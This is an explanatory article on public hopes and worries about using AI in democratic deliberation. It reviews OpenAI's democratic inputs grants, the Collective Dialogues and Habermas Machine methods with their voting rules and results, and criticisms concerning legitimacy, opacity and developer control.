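# Public hopes and anxieties about AI's role in its own governance and in democratic deliberation

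## What OpenAI's grant teams heard about AI in democratic processes

AI-assisted policymaking is the use of artificial intelligence to summarise public opinion, find points of agreement or draft rules, while people still make some or all of the decisions. Most experiments with it build on deliberation, a structured discussion in which people learn about an issue, hear each other's reasons and may change their views before a decision. A well-known form is the citizens' assembly, a group of residents that deliberates and makes recommendations. Organisers usually pick its members by lot to mirror the population. Assemblies need rooms, facilitators and days of people's time, which keeps them small. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read and write text in bulk, so they might sort thousands of comments or stand in for a human moderator.

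Legitimacy here means that people accept that a process had the right to produce its decision. The hard test is whether people who dislike the decision still accept this. Some of the first evidence on how participants feel about AI in democratic processes comes from experiments that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, funded in 2023.

### The grant programme

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), the OpenAI post that opened the call, defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and then decides by a transparent method. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and publish a report by 20 October, about three months after the winners were due to be chosen. The suggested questions were all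 about how models should behave, such as whether an assistant should give medical or legal advice. OpenAI also encouraged applicants to think about how AI could improve the democratic process itself. It said the results would not bind the company, at least for the time being.

A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applications across 113 countries. OpenAI published its account of what the teams learned, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*, on 16 January 2024. It wrote that AI had been useful in nearly all the projects, whether as a chat interface, for transcribing speech or for condensing data.

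In *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) analysed OpenAI's call and the teams' reports, and questioned members of about half the teams. They found that almost all the designs were variations on Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote on each other's, and attributed the similarity to OpenAI's demand for processes that scale. Participants were therefore discussing AI and, very often, using it to do so. The article opens with an exchange in which someone works out how ChatGPT should answer questions about abortion by talking it through with ChatGPT, which summarises their answer and asks for a personal story.

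### "Hopes and anxieties about the future of AI governance"

OpenAI summarized several findings in a few lines under this heading. They are worth separating because they come from different people and concern different things.

According to OpenAI, some participants "felt nervous" about AI helping to write policy, and wanted openness about when and how democratic processes use it. These are separate concerns. A person who is comfortable with AI drafting a policy may still want to know when and how the process uses it, and knowing this will not necessarily reassure someone who is nervous.

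In collaborations with a municipal government and roundtables with stakeholders, the Deliberation at Scale and Recursive Public teams found clear interest in how AI might improve democratic processes. They also found "an air of caution" about how much sway democratic bodies should give "to these systems and their developers". The mention of developers matters because a city official might trust a summarising tool but distrust the company that can change it overnight.

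The fifth claim is the most hopeful. Many teams found that people left the sessions more confident that the public could help guide AI, which is different from trusting AI more. OpenAI attributes this finding to Deliberation at Scale and to Collective Dialogues, a team that used AI to draft policies but left expert editing and a final vote to people.

OpenAI gives no counts for the first four claims, so a reader cannot tell how many participants were nervous, in how many of the ten projects, or in reply to what question. "Some" may well be an underestimate, because elsewhere in the same post OpenAI reports that online recruits in some projects leaned optimistic about AI and that most teams had serious trouble reaching people on the far side of the digital divide. One project, Inclusive.AI, found that participants' satisfaction with its process differed depending on whether they already trusted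 AI. Moats and Ganguly reasonably ask whether a process with an AI moderator can include sceptics, or whether sceptics need a human moderator.

### Recursive Public

Three organisations ran the first of the two projects behind the finding on caution: Chatham House, a British think tank; vTaiwan, a community of civic technologists whose online consultations have fed into Taiwanese legislation; and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation. Their report, *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023), describes an international cohort of 528 people, an international youth cohort of 327 and a Taiwanese cohort of 212.

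All three used Polis, which groups people by how they vote. The team then fed the statements from the international cohort's discussion of priorities into Talk to the City, a tool that extracts arguments with language models, groups those with similar meanings and labels each group. The team also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to summarise the youth cohort's discussion, and its summary closely matched the analysts' own.

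The international cohort was far from representative of the public. Just over half its members (52%) worked in or around AI, about 65% were men, and the team had recruited them through its website, social media, newsletters and professional contacts. Devine and colleagues defend this on the grounds that vTaiwan's method seeks out relevant voices rather than a statistical sample. That is a fair way to set an agenda, but the results can't be used to estimate how common a worry is.

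Two votes are relevant to the mood OpenAI described. In the international cohort, 75 people agreed and 6 disagreed that transparency in AI use requires legislation and regulation. In the youth cohort, 102 agreed and 36 disagreed that AI should not make decisions where there is an ethical dilemma. Both margins are wide, but only a minority of each cohort either agreed or disagreed. Neither statement is about AI in policymaking. The first covers all AI use, and the second came from a discussion of how AI should handle topics where human rights conflict with local laws or customs. A statement that businesses, governments and institutions should be transparent when they use AI is somewhat closer to the wish for disclosure, and it passed the team's threshold of 75% agreement.

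Caution about developers is easier to find in the report. One group of widely shared statements expressed the fear that AI would concentrate power in companies or the state. About 40 people also met face to face in Taiwan, the closest thing in the report to the roundtables OpenAI mentions. Most of them agreed that AI companies should not decide whether a model's output is biased, but they disagreed strongly about who should. They also discussed data use and whether models should adapt their output to local conditions. The team's summary of the meeting records nothing about what role AI should have in democratic procedure, which is the subject of OpenAI's sentence.

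Devine and colleagues, who build deliberative processes, expect AI summaries to raise "significant questions by participants", mainly about accuracy and whether the summaries preserve the content. They argue that acceptance will depend on openness about the tool and its methods. They believed that the models of 2023 could already write summaries as good as their analysts' or better, but expected human-written summaries to remain essential in the near term because regulators and governance bodies were not yet ready to trust AI-written ones.

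Talk to the City's output was also imperfect. It proposed nearly identical labels for two groups of statements, "AI and Environmental Sustainability" and "AI in Environmental Sustainability and Conservation". Analysts who read the statements saw that one group was about AI's own energy use and waste, while the other was about using AI against global warming and poaching. An official who saw only the labels would have combined the two groups, even though one criticized AI and the other supported using it more.

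### Deliberation at Scale

The Dutch team behind Deliberation at Scale, which soon renamed its application Common Ground, thought that something is lost when people vote alone at a screen. It put participants into video calls of three or four, with an AI facilitator, and had each group agree on its principles. Members of the team told Moats and Ganguly that the chatbot facilitators could be clunky, but that participants did not seem to mind and on the whole appeared to enjoy the calls and feel they had learned something. That is the organisers' impression of their own event, but it fits the interest in AI that OpenAI reported.

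*Common Ground* (2023), from the Dutch technology site Innovation Origins, gives figures for the third and final test from team member CeesJan Mol. The 449 participants expressed 6,835 opinions on 602 statements, most of which they had written themselves, and the team judged that people agreed on 226. This is decent evidence that strangers in small groups can find common ground, but with only about eleven opinions per statement, it is weak evidence that the 449 participants as a whole agreed on anything in particular. Mol also passed on two complaints, neither of them about AI having too much influence. Some people had left their group mid-discussion, and one participant could not tell whether anyone saw the answers, because nobody responded.

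According to the site's summary of the team's final report, participants wanted AI systems to be explainable and auditable, and were troubled by "black box" algorithms. Like the 75-to-6 vote in Recursive Public, these views are about AI in general.

OpenAI does not name the municipality, quote anyone who works there, or specify which of the two teams worked with it. Moats and Ganguly report that the Common Ground team saw pitfalls in handing control entirely to the public, since few people know much about both AI and the workings of government. The team thought such discussions may therefore serve best as a conversation starter with local authorities. On that view, an elected body keeps the final say, rather than the AI or the participants. The team has since become Dembrane, a civic technology venture, and has applied its method to subjects other than AI.

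The caution has two named sources, neither of which provides much quantitative evidence. Recursive Public's votes and the Taiwan meeting show support for the part about developers, but the part about AI systems gaining influence over democratic institutions rests on OpenAI's paraphrase.

### Objections to company-run deliberation

OpenAI chose the teams, set the terms and wrote up the findings, and critics have objected to this. Marci Harris of the civic technology group Popvox argued in a talk that a process which binds nobody is by definition not democratic, and amounts to "market research". Moats and Ganguly cite her remark and add that participants cannot inspect the technology of a company that keeps its training data and methods to itself, and that calling the programme a "pilot" postpones awkward questions about who owns the technology and its profits. Most of the team members they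 spoke to had enjoyed the programme and found OpenAI admirably hands-off. Many also had the impression that the company was not very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan.

Harris's definition is too strict, since citizens' assemblies mostly just make recommendations too. A better objection is that a company, unlike a council, doesn't have to face voters if it ignores an assembly. OpenAI had anticipated some of this. It listed "participation washing", the use of token consultation as cover, among the dangers that applicants should address, and described the programme as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it.

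The problem extends beyond OpenAI. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines the purpose, design and outcomes of OpenAI's programme and of deliberations that Google, Meta and Anthropic commissioned. A member of the committee that advised OpenAI on grant applications had also seen Meta's Community Forums from the inside. In an article in The Living Library, this adviser praises the forums as a proof of concept but argues that a truly democratic process would give participants more power and be more public. Meta has moved a little towards making the process more public. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, the company promised to publish more about how it uses the results, and Stanford's lab was to hold calls with past participants to tell them what had happened to their input.

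Another objection would apply even if a company adopted every recommendation. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic legitimacy depends partly on the power to revoke consent. On this argument, the public needs a way to raise problems collectively once a model is in use, as well as a role in writing its rules.

### What OpenAI did with public input afterwards

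In January 2024 OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team, which would build public input into the behaviour of its models. OpenAI published the first full account of such work, *Collective alignment* (2025), in August 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible chatbot answers to each of a series of contentious prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants' rankings matched the model's about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

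OpenAI discloses in some detail how it turned those gaps into proposed rules. It tried two routes:

- In the automated one, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, drafted changes to the Model Spec and tested which of them brought the rankings closer to the participants'.
- In the "human-first" one, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a reasoning model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them.

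The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated route missed. But a researcher cannot read everything once the number of participants grows. Proposals from both routes then went to internal review, where OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest.

This partly answers the charge that the exercise was market research, because public disagreement did change the document, though the company chose which disagreements counted. It also provides some of the disclosure that participants had asked for in 2023. OpenAI acknowledges that an update process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy", since people find such parts harder to interpret. It also admits that it did not take the final proposals back to the participants to ask whether it had understood them. That check would have taken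 little work compared with the rest of the exercise, and it is the one most likely to matter to people who are nervous about AI writing policy.

In a second publication, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the criteria that the same participants had written or rated for a good answer. Language models first removed entries that were unclear, contradictory or irrelevant, which left around 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The researchers then used language models and human review to condense these into a core list of at most four per prompt, which they acknowledge often reflects the dominant views in the group. OpenAI published both lists, so anyone can see what was left out. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the fuller list includes a criterion that the model should leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asks for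 it, and another that it should give the Islamic context. Neither made the core list, which does include a criterion on the effects on gender equality that fits poorly with the request to stick to economics.

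## Collective Dialogues: rules drafted with AI and approved by people

OpenAI also reported that the public still saw the Collective Dialogues team's process as trustworthy and legitimate, which might reassure people who are nervous about AI writing policy. It credited the mix of AI with steps that people carry out or decide, such as expert curation of the AI-written clauses and the final vote. The evidence comes from three runs with the American public, which Konya, Schirch and colleagues describe in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023).

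A collective dialogue is an online session in which a moderator sends participants background information, polls and open questions. Participants answer in their own words and then vote on each other's answers. The team used Remesh, a commercial platform that lead author Andrew Konya cofounded, so he has a stake in the method's success.

### From public dialogue to final vote

Each run produced a set of guidelines for how AI assistants should handle one subject, in six steps:

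1. In a first dialogue, 250 to 300 people learn about the issue, answer questions and vote on some of one another's answers. A machine-learning model predicts how each person would have voted on the rest.
2. Software selects the answers with the broadest predicted support. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, summarises them, drafts 30 to 40 policy clauses and helps to score how well the answers justify each clause.
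3. The organisers read the scored list and choose 7 to 15 clauses as a first draft.
4. Experts suggest changes, and the organisers revise the draft.
5. In a second dialogue, another 250 to 300 people criticise the draft and give reasons for and against it. The organisers revise it again and compile the most widely shared reasons into a "citizens' statement".
6. About 1,000 people read the policy and the statement, then vote on each clause and on the whole. GPT-4 also checks the clauses against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It found no conflicts in any of the three policies.

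People make most of the decisions, but AI predicts votes as well as helping to draft the rules. Each run collected around 5,000 written answers and nearly 100,000 votes, or roughly 20 votes per answer from all groups together, so a figure for how many Republicans or under-25s agreed with a particular answer is mostly a prediction. The last step is the only one in which everyone votes on everything.

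OpenAI's description of the human steps is also slightly inaccurate, because the organisers did the curating and the experts came in afterwards. The organisers also chose the experts through their personal networks and decided which feedback to act on. Konya and colleagues consider this a weakness of the process and warn that biased or ignorant facilitators could harm its legitimacy. They suggest standardising these decisions and being much more open about them.

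Editing by human experts can also make a policy less popular with the public. Doctors who read the medical draft asked for a ranking of sources, with medical societies' guidelines at the top and individual doctors' opinions at the bottom, and the organisers added one. In the final vote, 64% supported the ranking, the second-lowest share among the policy's eleven clauses. The doctors may well have been right to ask for it.

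### The lowest-group rule

The software in step 2 looks for answers that no demographic group dislikes much. It gives each answer the lowest level of agreement found in any group:

b = min(a₁, a₂, …, a_N)

Here a₁ is the share of the first group that agrees, a₂ the share of the second, and so on through N groups defined by age, gender, religion, race and political party.

One question in the vaccine run was what an AI assistant should do when medical opinion is divided. Three of the answers each had 55% agreement overall. The first, to give people all the available information and refer them to the CDC, the US public health agency, had 63% agreement among people aged 55 and over but only 46% among the youngest group. The second was to explain that there is a debate and set out the arguments. Its lowest figure across the age, religion and gender groups was 51%, among the non-religious, so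 it ranks above the first on those groups. The third, to avoid the topic altogether, also had a low of 51%, so the rule can't choose between it and the second, even though they contradict each other.

GPT-4 then turns the best-ranked answers into clauses. To score a clause, the software first finds the answer that best supports it. GPT-4 rates from 0 to 1 how strongly the clause follows from that answer (its entailment), and the software multiplies this rating by the answer's lowest-group agreement. In the team's example, the entailment is 0.8 and the agreement is 0.6, so the clause scores 0.48.

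That example shows why somebody should check the list. The participant's answer was about users who clearly intend to make a health decision based on what the AI tells them. GPT-4 left that condition out of its clause, under which the AI should provide links to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. GPT-4 also graded the clause it had written. But the organisers saw the original answer beside each clause, so they could catch this kind of change.

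The rule is attractive because it prevents a large group from simply outvoting a small one. In a talk OpenAI hosted in April 2024, Teddy Lee of its Collective Alignment team presented it as an addition to majority rule. A policy would need a minimum level of support in every group, and low support in any group would be a reason to find out what that group objected to.

The drawback is that the least agreeable group settles the score, whatever its size. Konya and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a more flexible formula, a weighted average in which each group's agreement has the weight

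e^(α(b − a)) × s^β

where a is the group's agreement, b the lowest agreement of any group, and s the group's share of the population. With α at 0 and β at 1, this gives ordinary overall agreement. As α grows very large and β goes to 0, only the lowest group counts. Somebody still has to pick α and β, and the team leaves open which values are right.

Neither version protects a minority that is spread across all the demographic groups. OpenAI reported that every session included a few people who felt strongly that it was always wrong to restrict which questions AI assistants answer. They could lose every vote without lowering support in any group by much. Grouping people by how they vote, as Polis does, might reveal them, an option Konya and colleagues mention.

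### Three runs

| Policy | Participants | Recruitment cost | Support overall | Support in lowest group | Support for regular updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | $12,000 | 75% | 70% | 74% |
| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | $9,651 | 81% | 75% | 92% |
| Vaccine information | 1,600 | $9,544 | 78% | 72% | 88% |

Each run took about two weeks. The costs cover recruiting participants but not the organisers' time. Even so, a run is much cheaper than a citizens' assembly, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

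At a demo day that OpenAI held in September 2023, the team's presenter acknowledged that the broad support in its first results might only mean that the issue was not contentious. Vaccines were a harder test, and 87% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported the policy on them. That support is impressive, though much of the policy is advice that few people would oppose. The clause that AI should always suggest consulting a medical professional had 94% support. Support was lowest, at 64%, for the more politically contentious clause on what to do when there is no medical consensus.

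OpenAI's post put average support for a clause on regular updating at 85%, which is the mean of the 74%, 92% and 88% in the last column of the table. The wording OpenAI quotes is from the medical policy, where support was lowest. The version for wars and conflicts, which had the most support, also included a promise to communicate changes transparently and promptly. That promise may have raised support, but people also liked the wars policy better in general.

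Konya and colleagues also asked participants, before and after the first and second dialogues, whether the public has useful insights for guiding how AI assistants answer difficult questions. The share who said yes rose every time. This is the main evidence for OpenAI's finding that people became more hopeful about the public's ability to guide AI. The evidence is modest because there was no comparison group, and people who have just spent a session giving their opinions have some reason to think opinions are useful.

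In the final dialogue, the team asked about support for the policy both before and after people reviewed its clauses one by one. Here too, support rose every time. The dialogue's outline places the overall support question after the clauses, so the 75 to 81% is probably the higher of the two readings.

### What people trusted

At the end of each dialogue, participants said how much they agreed with three statements. Overall, 87% found the experience enjoyable or meaningful, 79% believed the team would use their contributions appropriately, and 75% tended to trust the process. Trust was 69% in the first dialogues, 76% in the second and 82% in the final ones, where people saw a finished policy. The 75% figure seems to weight the three stages about equally, but nearly two-thirds of all participants were in the final dialogues, so the share of individuals who expressed trust was probably closer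 to 79%.

These are good numbers, but OpenAI's word "legitimate" is an inference from them. The statement on trust was that the participant would "trust this process to create a policy which reflects informed public consensus". Someone can believe that a policy reflects the consensus and still deny that the process had the right to produce it, particularly if they are on the losing side. None of the three statements covered that.

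A bigger problem is that participants may not have known about AI's role when they rated the process. Konya and colleagues reproduce the explanation that people in the second dialogue on wars and conflicts read just before giving their ratings. It describes an earlier session that gathered the public's views, after which "we identified points of consensus and created an initial policy". It says that experts then refined the policy, and that the team would revise it again using the participants' feedback. It doesn't mention GPT-4 or the model that predicted most of the votes, so readers would naturally assume that people had found the consensus and written the clauses.

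It is unclear from the paper whether participants learned about GPT-4 at another point. The published outlines of the dialogues include education about AI assistants and the policy issue, but not about the AI tools used to write the draft. According to the paper, though, participants in the final dialogue learned about "the policy development process", which could have included those tools.

Even with full disclosure, the claim would remain untested, because no run was done without AI for comparison. The team also did not vary the human steps, so it is unclear whether the final vote or the expert editing affected trust. A proper test would involve telling a random half of the participants that GPT-4 had drafted the clauses, or removing one human step for some of them. The lack of such a test matters because later survey experiments have found an AI penalty, meaning that people are less willing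 to take part when they learn that AI does a task.

### Too few worried people

The team recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel, and balanced the sample against the census, but not on attitudes to AI. In the final vote on medical advice, 31% of participants were more excited than concerned about AI, 43% were equally excited and concerned, and 26% were more concerned than excited. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of Americans, the shares were 10%, 36% and 52%.

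This affects the result because the groups voted differently. Support for the medical policy was 87% among the excited, 78% among the evenly split and 54% among the concerned. With the sample's own shares, the average is the published figure:

0.31 × 87 + 0.43 × 78 + 0.26 × 54 ≈ 75%

Pew's shares add up to 98%, so the reweighted sum has to be divided by 0.98:

(0.10 × 87 + 0.36 × 78 + 0.52 × 54) ÷ 0.98 ≈ 66%

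Opposition rises from about 12% to 18% by the same method, and the rest are unsure. Konya and colleagues made a similar estimate and wrote that true support could be as much as 10% lower than they measured. They note that their estimate assumes Pew's figures are exactly right and still current, and that attitude to AI is the only thing that needs correcting. But education and ethnicity also need some correction, because about half the sample had only a high-school education, compared with 28% in the census, and Hispanic people made up 7% instead of 19%.

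Two-thirds is still a clear majority, but the figure for the least supportive group is affected more. The team reported that no demographic group's support for the medical policy fell below 70%, but if it had treated people who are more concerned than excited about AI as a group, the lowest figure would have been 54%. According to Pew, about half the country is in this group. OpenAI's claim about trust most needs to hold for these people, but the paper does not break down the trust results by attitude to AI. Their trust was probably below average too, although some may have opposed the medical policy because they don't want AI giving medical advice at all, however the rules are written.

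### Later versions

The method has also been used outside the grant programme. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* uses Remesh and Prolific to gather regular public input on AI from around the world. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the most demanding use so far, among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024.

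Trust was low there, so the organisers made the human steps stricter. Representatives of each side jointly reviewed the questions, the statements that AI had distilled from participants' answers, and the final results. Native speakers checked the wording. In the final vote, every participant voted on every statement, and the organisers used no AI predictions. Konya and colleagues explain that errors by the AI or the experts could "rightfully delegitimize" any claim to have found common ground, and that a simple vote guards against this. They also told participants that Google Translate was translating their answers during the live session.

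Every final statement had at least 84% agreement on each side, and a demand for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages had at least 92%. The participants were self-selected peacebuilders, but the project shows that people in a bitter conflict will use such a process and endorse its output. It is reasonable to guess that the human steps persuaded them, but the organisers ran no controlled experiments on how the process affected participants.

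The project also exposed a weakness in the lowest-group rule. When there are many groups, one mistaken prediction of low support can eliminate a statement that would have united the two sides. The organisers therefore added a second ranking method, borrowed from Community Notes on X, that estimates how much people agree with a statement after allowing for which side they are on.

Another weakness, for which they had no fix, is that people agree more readily on vague statements than on specific ones, so any method that rewards agreement tends to favour vague statements. This may help explain why *Chain of Alignment* (2024), a successor, produced objectives for AI behaviour that had the support of at least 96% of the US public, give or take two points. The public set only the objectives, and experts worked out the rules for meeting them.

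## The Habermas Machine and other tests with people who used AI in deliberation

The Collective Dialogues team never ran its process without AI, so it could not tell how much the AI contributed. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built an AI mediator that reads participants' opinions and writes statements meant to express what they share, then compared it with people doing the same task. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiments, which involved 5,734 participants in the UK.

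### How the system writes a statement

Participants usually worked in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They did not talk to each other. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, typically about 65 words.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
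4. Software holds an election using the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats the procedure to produce several statements.
5. The participants rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, and participants rank these too.
8. Participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

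People make the final decision on the statements they see, but other statements have already been filtered out using a model's predictions of how each person would vote.

### An invented election

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs. Suppose the system has drafted three statements on the voting age. Statement A would lower it to 16 for all elections, B would lower it for local elections only, and C would keep it at 18. The five members of the group rank them as follows:

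- Two people prefer A to B and B to C.
- Two people prefer C to B and B to A.
- One person prefers B to A and A to C.

If only first choices counted, A and C would tie with two votes each and B would come last. But B beats each of them 3 to 2 head-to-head, because both supporters of A prefer B to C and both supporters of C prefer B to A. Under the Schulze method, a candidate that beats every rival wins, so B wins as the compromise, even though only one person ranked it first.

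Sometimes no candidate beats all the others, for example, when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, each only as strong as its narrowest win, and selects the candidate with the strongest chains.

The method also stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model writes all 16. If only first choices counted, a near-copy of A could take one of A's two votes and let C win.

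The winner depends on both the voting rule and the model's predictions. An instant runoff, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, would remove B and elect A by 3 to 2. If the model wrongly predicted that the fifth person preferred A to B, A would beat both rivals and win the simulated election. The group might never see B, so nobody would know to object.

The language model was already dated when the paper came out in October 2024. It was a version of Chinchilla, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, and the team collected its data in 2023. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, calls the model fairly rudimentary by 2025 standards. The explainer also reports, from the paper's supplement, that the small ranking model trained on real participants' rankings predicted people's preferences better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model that had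 only received instructions. A current model with the same training would probably write better statements, but that would not settle whether people want AI in the role.

### Results

The comparison with human mediators involved 439 of the participants, in 75 groups. The team randomly chose one member of each group as mediator, trained them to write group statements and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. They also endorsed the AI's statements more strongly, even after the team adjusted for their greater length (126 words on average, against 105).

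The AI's win was modest, and the human mediators it beat were not professionals. The contest compared only first drafts, with no critique round. A further 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. They saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority view.

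Groups were less divided afterwards. The team measured agreement as the share of a group on one side of a question minus the share on the other, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first of three cohorts, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Among another 372 people, who read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, agreement did not change.

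Not all of this should be credited to AI, because opinions converged by a similar amount in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the AI's. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the cause may be mediation itself, whoever does it. The AI's clearest advantage is speed, since it wrote statements in seconds while people needed several minutes.

The critiques seem to have increased the weight of minority opinions in the group statements. People in the minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. By comparing the wording of the statements with that of the opinions, the team estimated that the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, matching their share of the group, and the revised ones a weight of 0.36. Opinion still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority in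 20 to 26%.

The team also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that recruits for assemblies, selected them to mirror the UK population. They met for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions, without the expert evidence that a normal assembly would hear. Agreement rose here too. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population and from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, but views on Brexit did not change.

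When many separate groups shift in the same direction, the AI may have pushed them. The team checked whether groups that saw more statements leaning towards one side moved further to that side, and found no statistically significant link. But the estimated effect was in that direction, and an assembly of 200 people is too small to rule out a modest effect.

### Liking a statement and accepting the process

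Tessler and colleagues write that their general procedure was to tell participants that an algorithm generated the group statements. The article does not specify whether people in the contest with human mediators knew which statement was which. If they did not, the 56% result reflects only their judgment of the writing. If they did, the result is more favorable to AI, because people preferred its work despite knowing the source, which would contrast with the AI penalty in later surveys. Either way, the experiments can't show whether disclosure raised or lowered trust, because the team did not compare informed participants with uninformed ones.

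In two-thirds of rounds, participants chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view. But they were judging a paragraph in a paid study, and their choices had no consequences for anyone. To accept AI's role in a binding decision, people would have to live with the outcome, even if it was bad, and still regard the process as legitimate.

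A session on compulsory voting, which *habermas machine* reproduces from the supplement, shows the difference. The first winning statement was mainly against compulsion and proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, which none of the five participants had suggested. Four ended up agreeing that the government should not fine people who don't vote. The fifth dropped out before the critiques and still disagreed at the end.

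This worked well as an exercise, and the new proposal was a sensible compromise. If a government had acted on the statement, though, the fifth person could fairly have complained that the policy came from software rather than from any citizen. The experiments did not test whether someone in that position would accept the result. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that some people may object on principle to a computer generating political ideas.

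### Criticisms and the team's replies

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that isolated people exchanging text with a machine are not deliberating. He says people learn what lies behind a disagreement through the friction of dealing with each other, and a tool that removes this friction may produce only the appearance of consensus. He also objects that the team did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* similarly argues that the design overvalues agreement and reduces people's part to producing and rating opinions in private.

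Some of the team responded to such criticisms in the essay *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), first presented at a Columbia University workshop in April 2025. They concede that their procedure largely lacks trust and empathy between participants, but they see a benefit in privacy, because people may be more candid when nobody can judge them. They also cite their surveys, in which participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one. Their main reply is that in-person assemblies exclude nearly everyone affected by a decision, and AI could let far more people take part.

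That reply is reasonable but unproven, since the team tested no group larger than five. The team also suggested that a human facilitator could use the system to draft statements, then edit them before showing them to a group that meets and talks, which would answer Sætra's objection more directly.

A second criticism is that the system is opaque. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, a short summary of a letter by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, people may trust the system because it seems objective and because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method. In the invented election, for example, another standard voting rule would have picked a different statement, which would surprise a participant who thinks the software simply finds the common view.

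In the essay, Tessler and colleagues agree that opacity can undermine legitimacy and propose remedies. The system could show people its predictions of their votes and let them correct those predictions. With 1,000 residents, it could first find common ground within 100 tables of ten, then within clusters of ten tables, and finally across the clusters, so that people could check the statement at each level. They also argue that the public can inspect and change an explicit voting rule, for example to give minorities more weight. These are good ideas, but the essay reports no tests of them.

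The team offers least on how to limit the control of the system's owner. Whoever runs an AI mediator chooses its training data, its voting rule, and usually the questions. In DeepMind's experiments, a language model proposed the questions and the researchers vetted them. An owner with an interest in the result could bias it without changing anyone's opinion. The essay recommends continuous monitoring and human intervention when the system goes wrong, but Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and deploy it. OpenAI's grant teams had heard the same worry about developers in 2023.

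### Losing a vote after hearing the other side

A trial at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) came closer to testing legitimacy because it made every participant lose. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 181 Americans through Prolific for *AI and Collective Decisions*. The team included Michiel Bakker, who co-led the DeepMind paper.

About half the participants first gave a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI, which asked about their lives and their views on three workplace policies. Everyone then voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. They saw a notice that an AI model had generated the proposals from participants' interviews.

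About half of each group also saw a chart that placed every interviewee by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. These participants had to open the profiles of a likely opponent, a likely supporter and someone in between, and could hear these people describe their experiences in their own voices. They could also report that the system had predicted their position incorrectly, much as the DeepMind essay recommends.

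Finally, everyone learned that the decision had gone against them. The researchers had set this outcome in advance and selected the profiles so that average support on the chart matched it.

Among people who had not been interviewed, those who saw the chart and profiles trusted the decision more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and felt they understood it better, by 0.77. These are large effects for a few minutes of listening. Their willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, a smaller and less certain effect. They still opposed the decision, and their support for the policies themselves did not measurably change.

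The interview did less. It made people feel more heard, but had no clear effect on trust. It also weakened the effect of the chart. For people who had given an interview, seeing the chart and profiles raised trust by only

0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18

standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing. If that is right, it is awkward for real assemblies, where the people who lose have usually put in a lot of effort.

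The trial also shows that people can trust a process more than it deserves. In follow-up interviews, some participants said they had suspected the vote percentages were not real. They were right, but the recordings in the profiles were genuine, and one participant was reassured by hearing their own. An organiser who wanted to rig a decision could gain trust in the same way.

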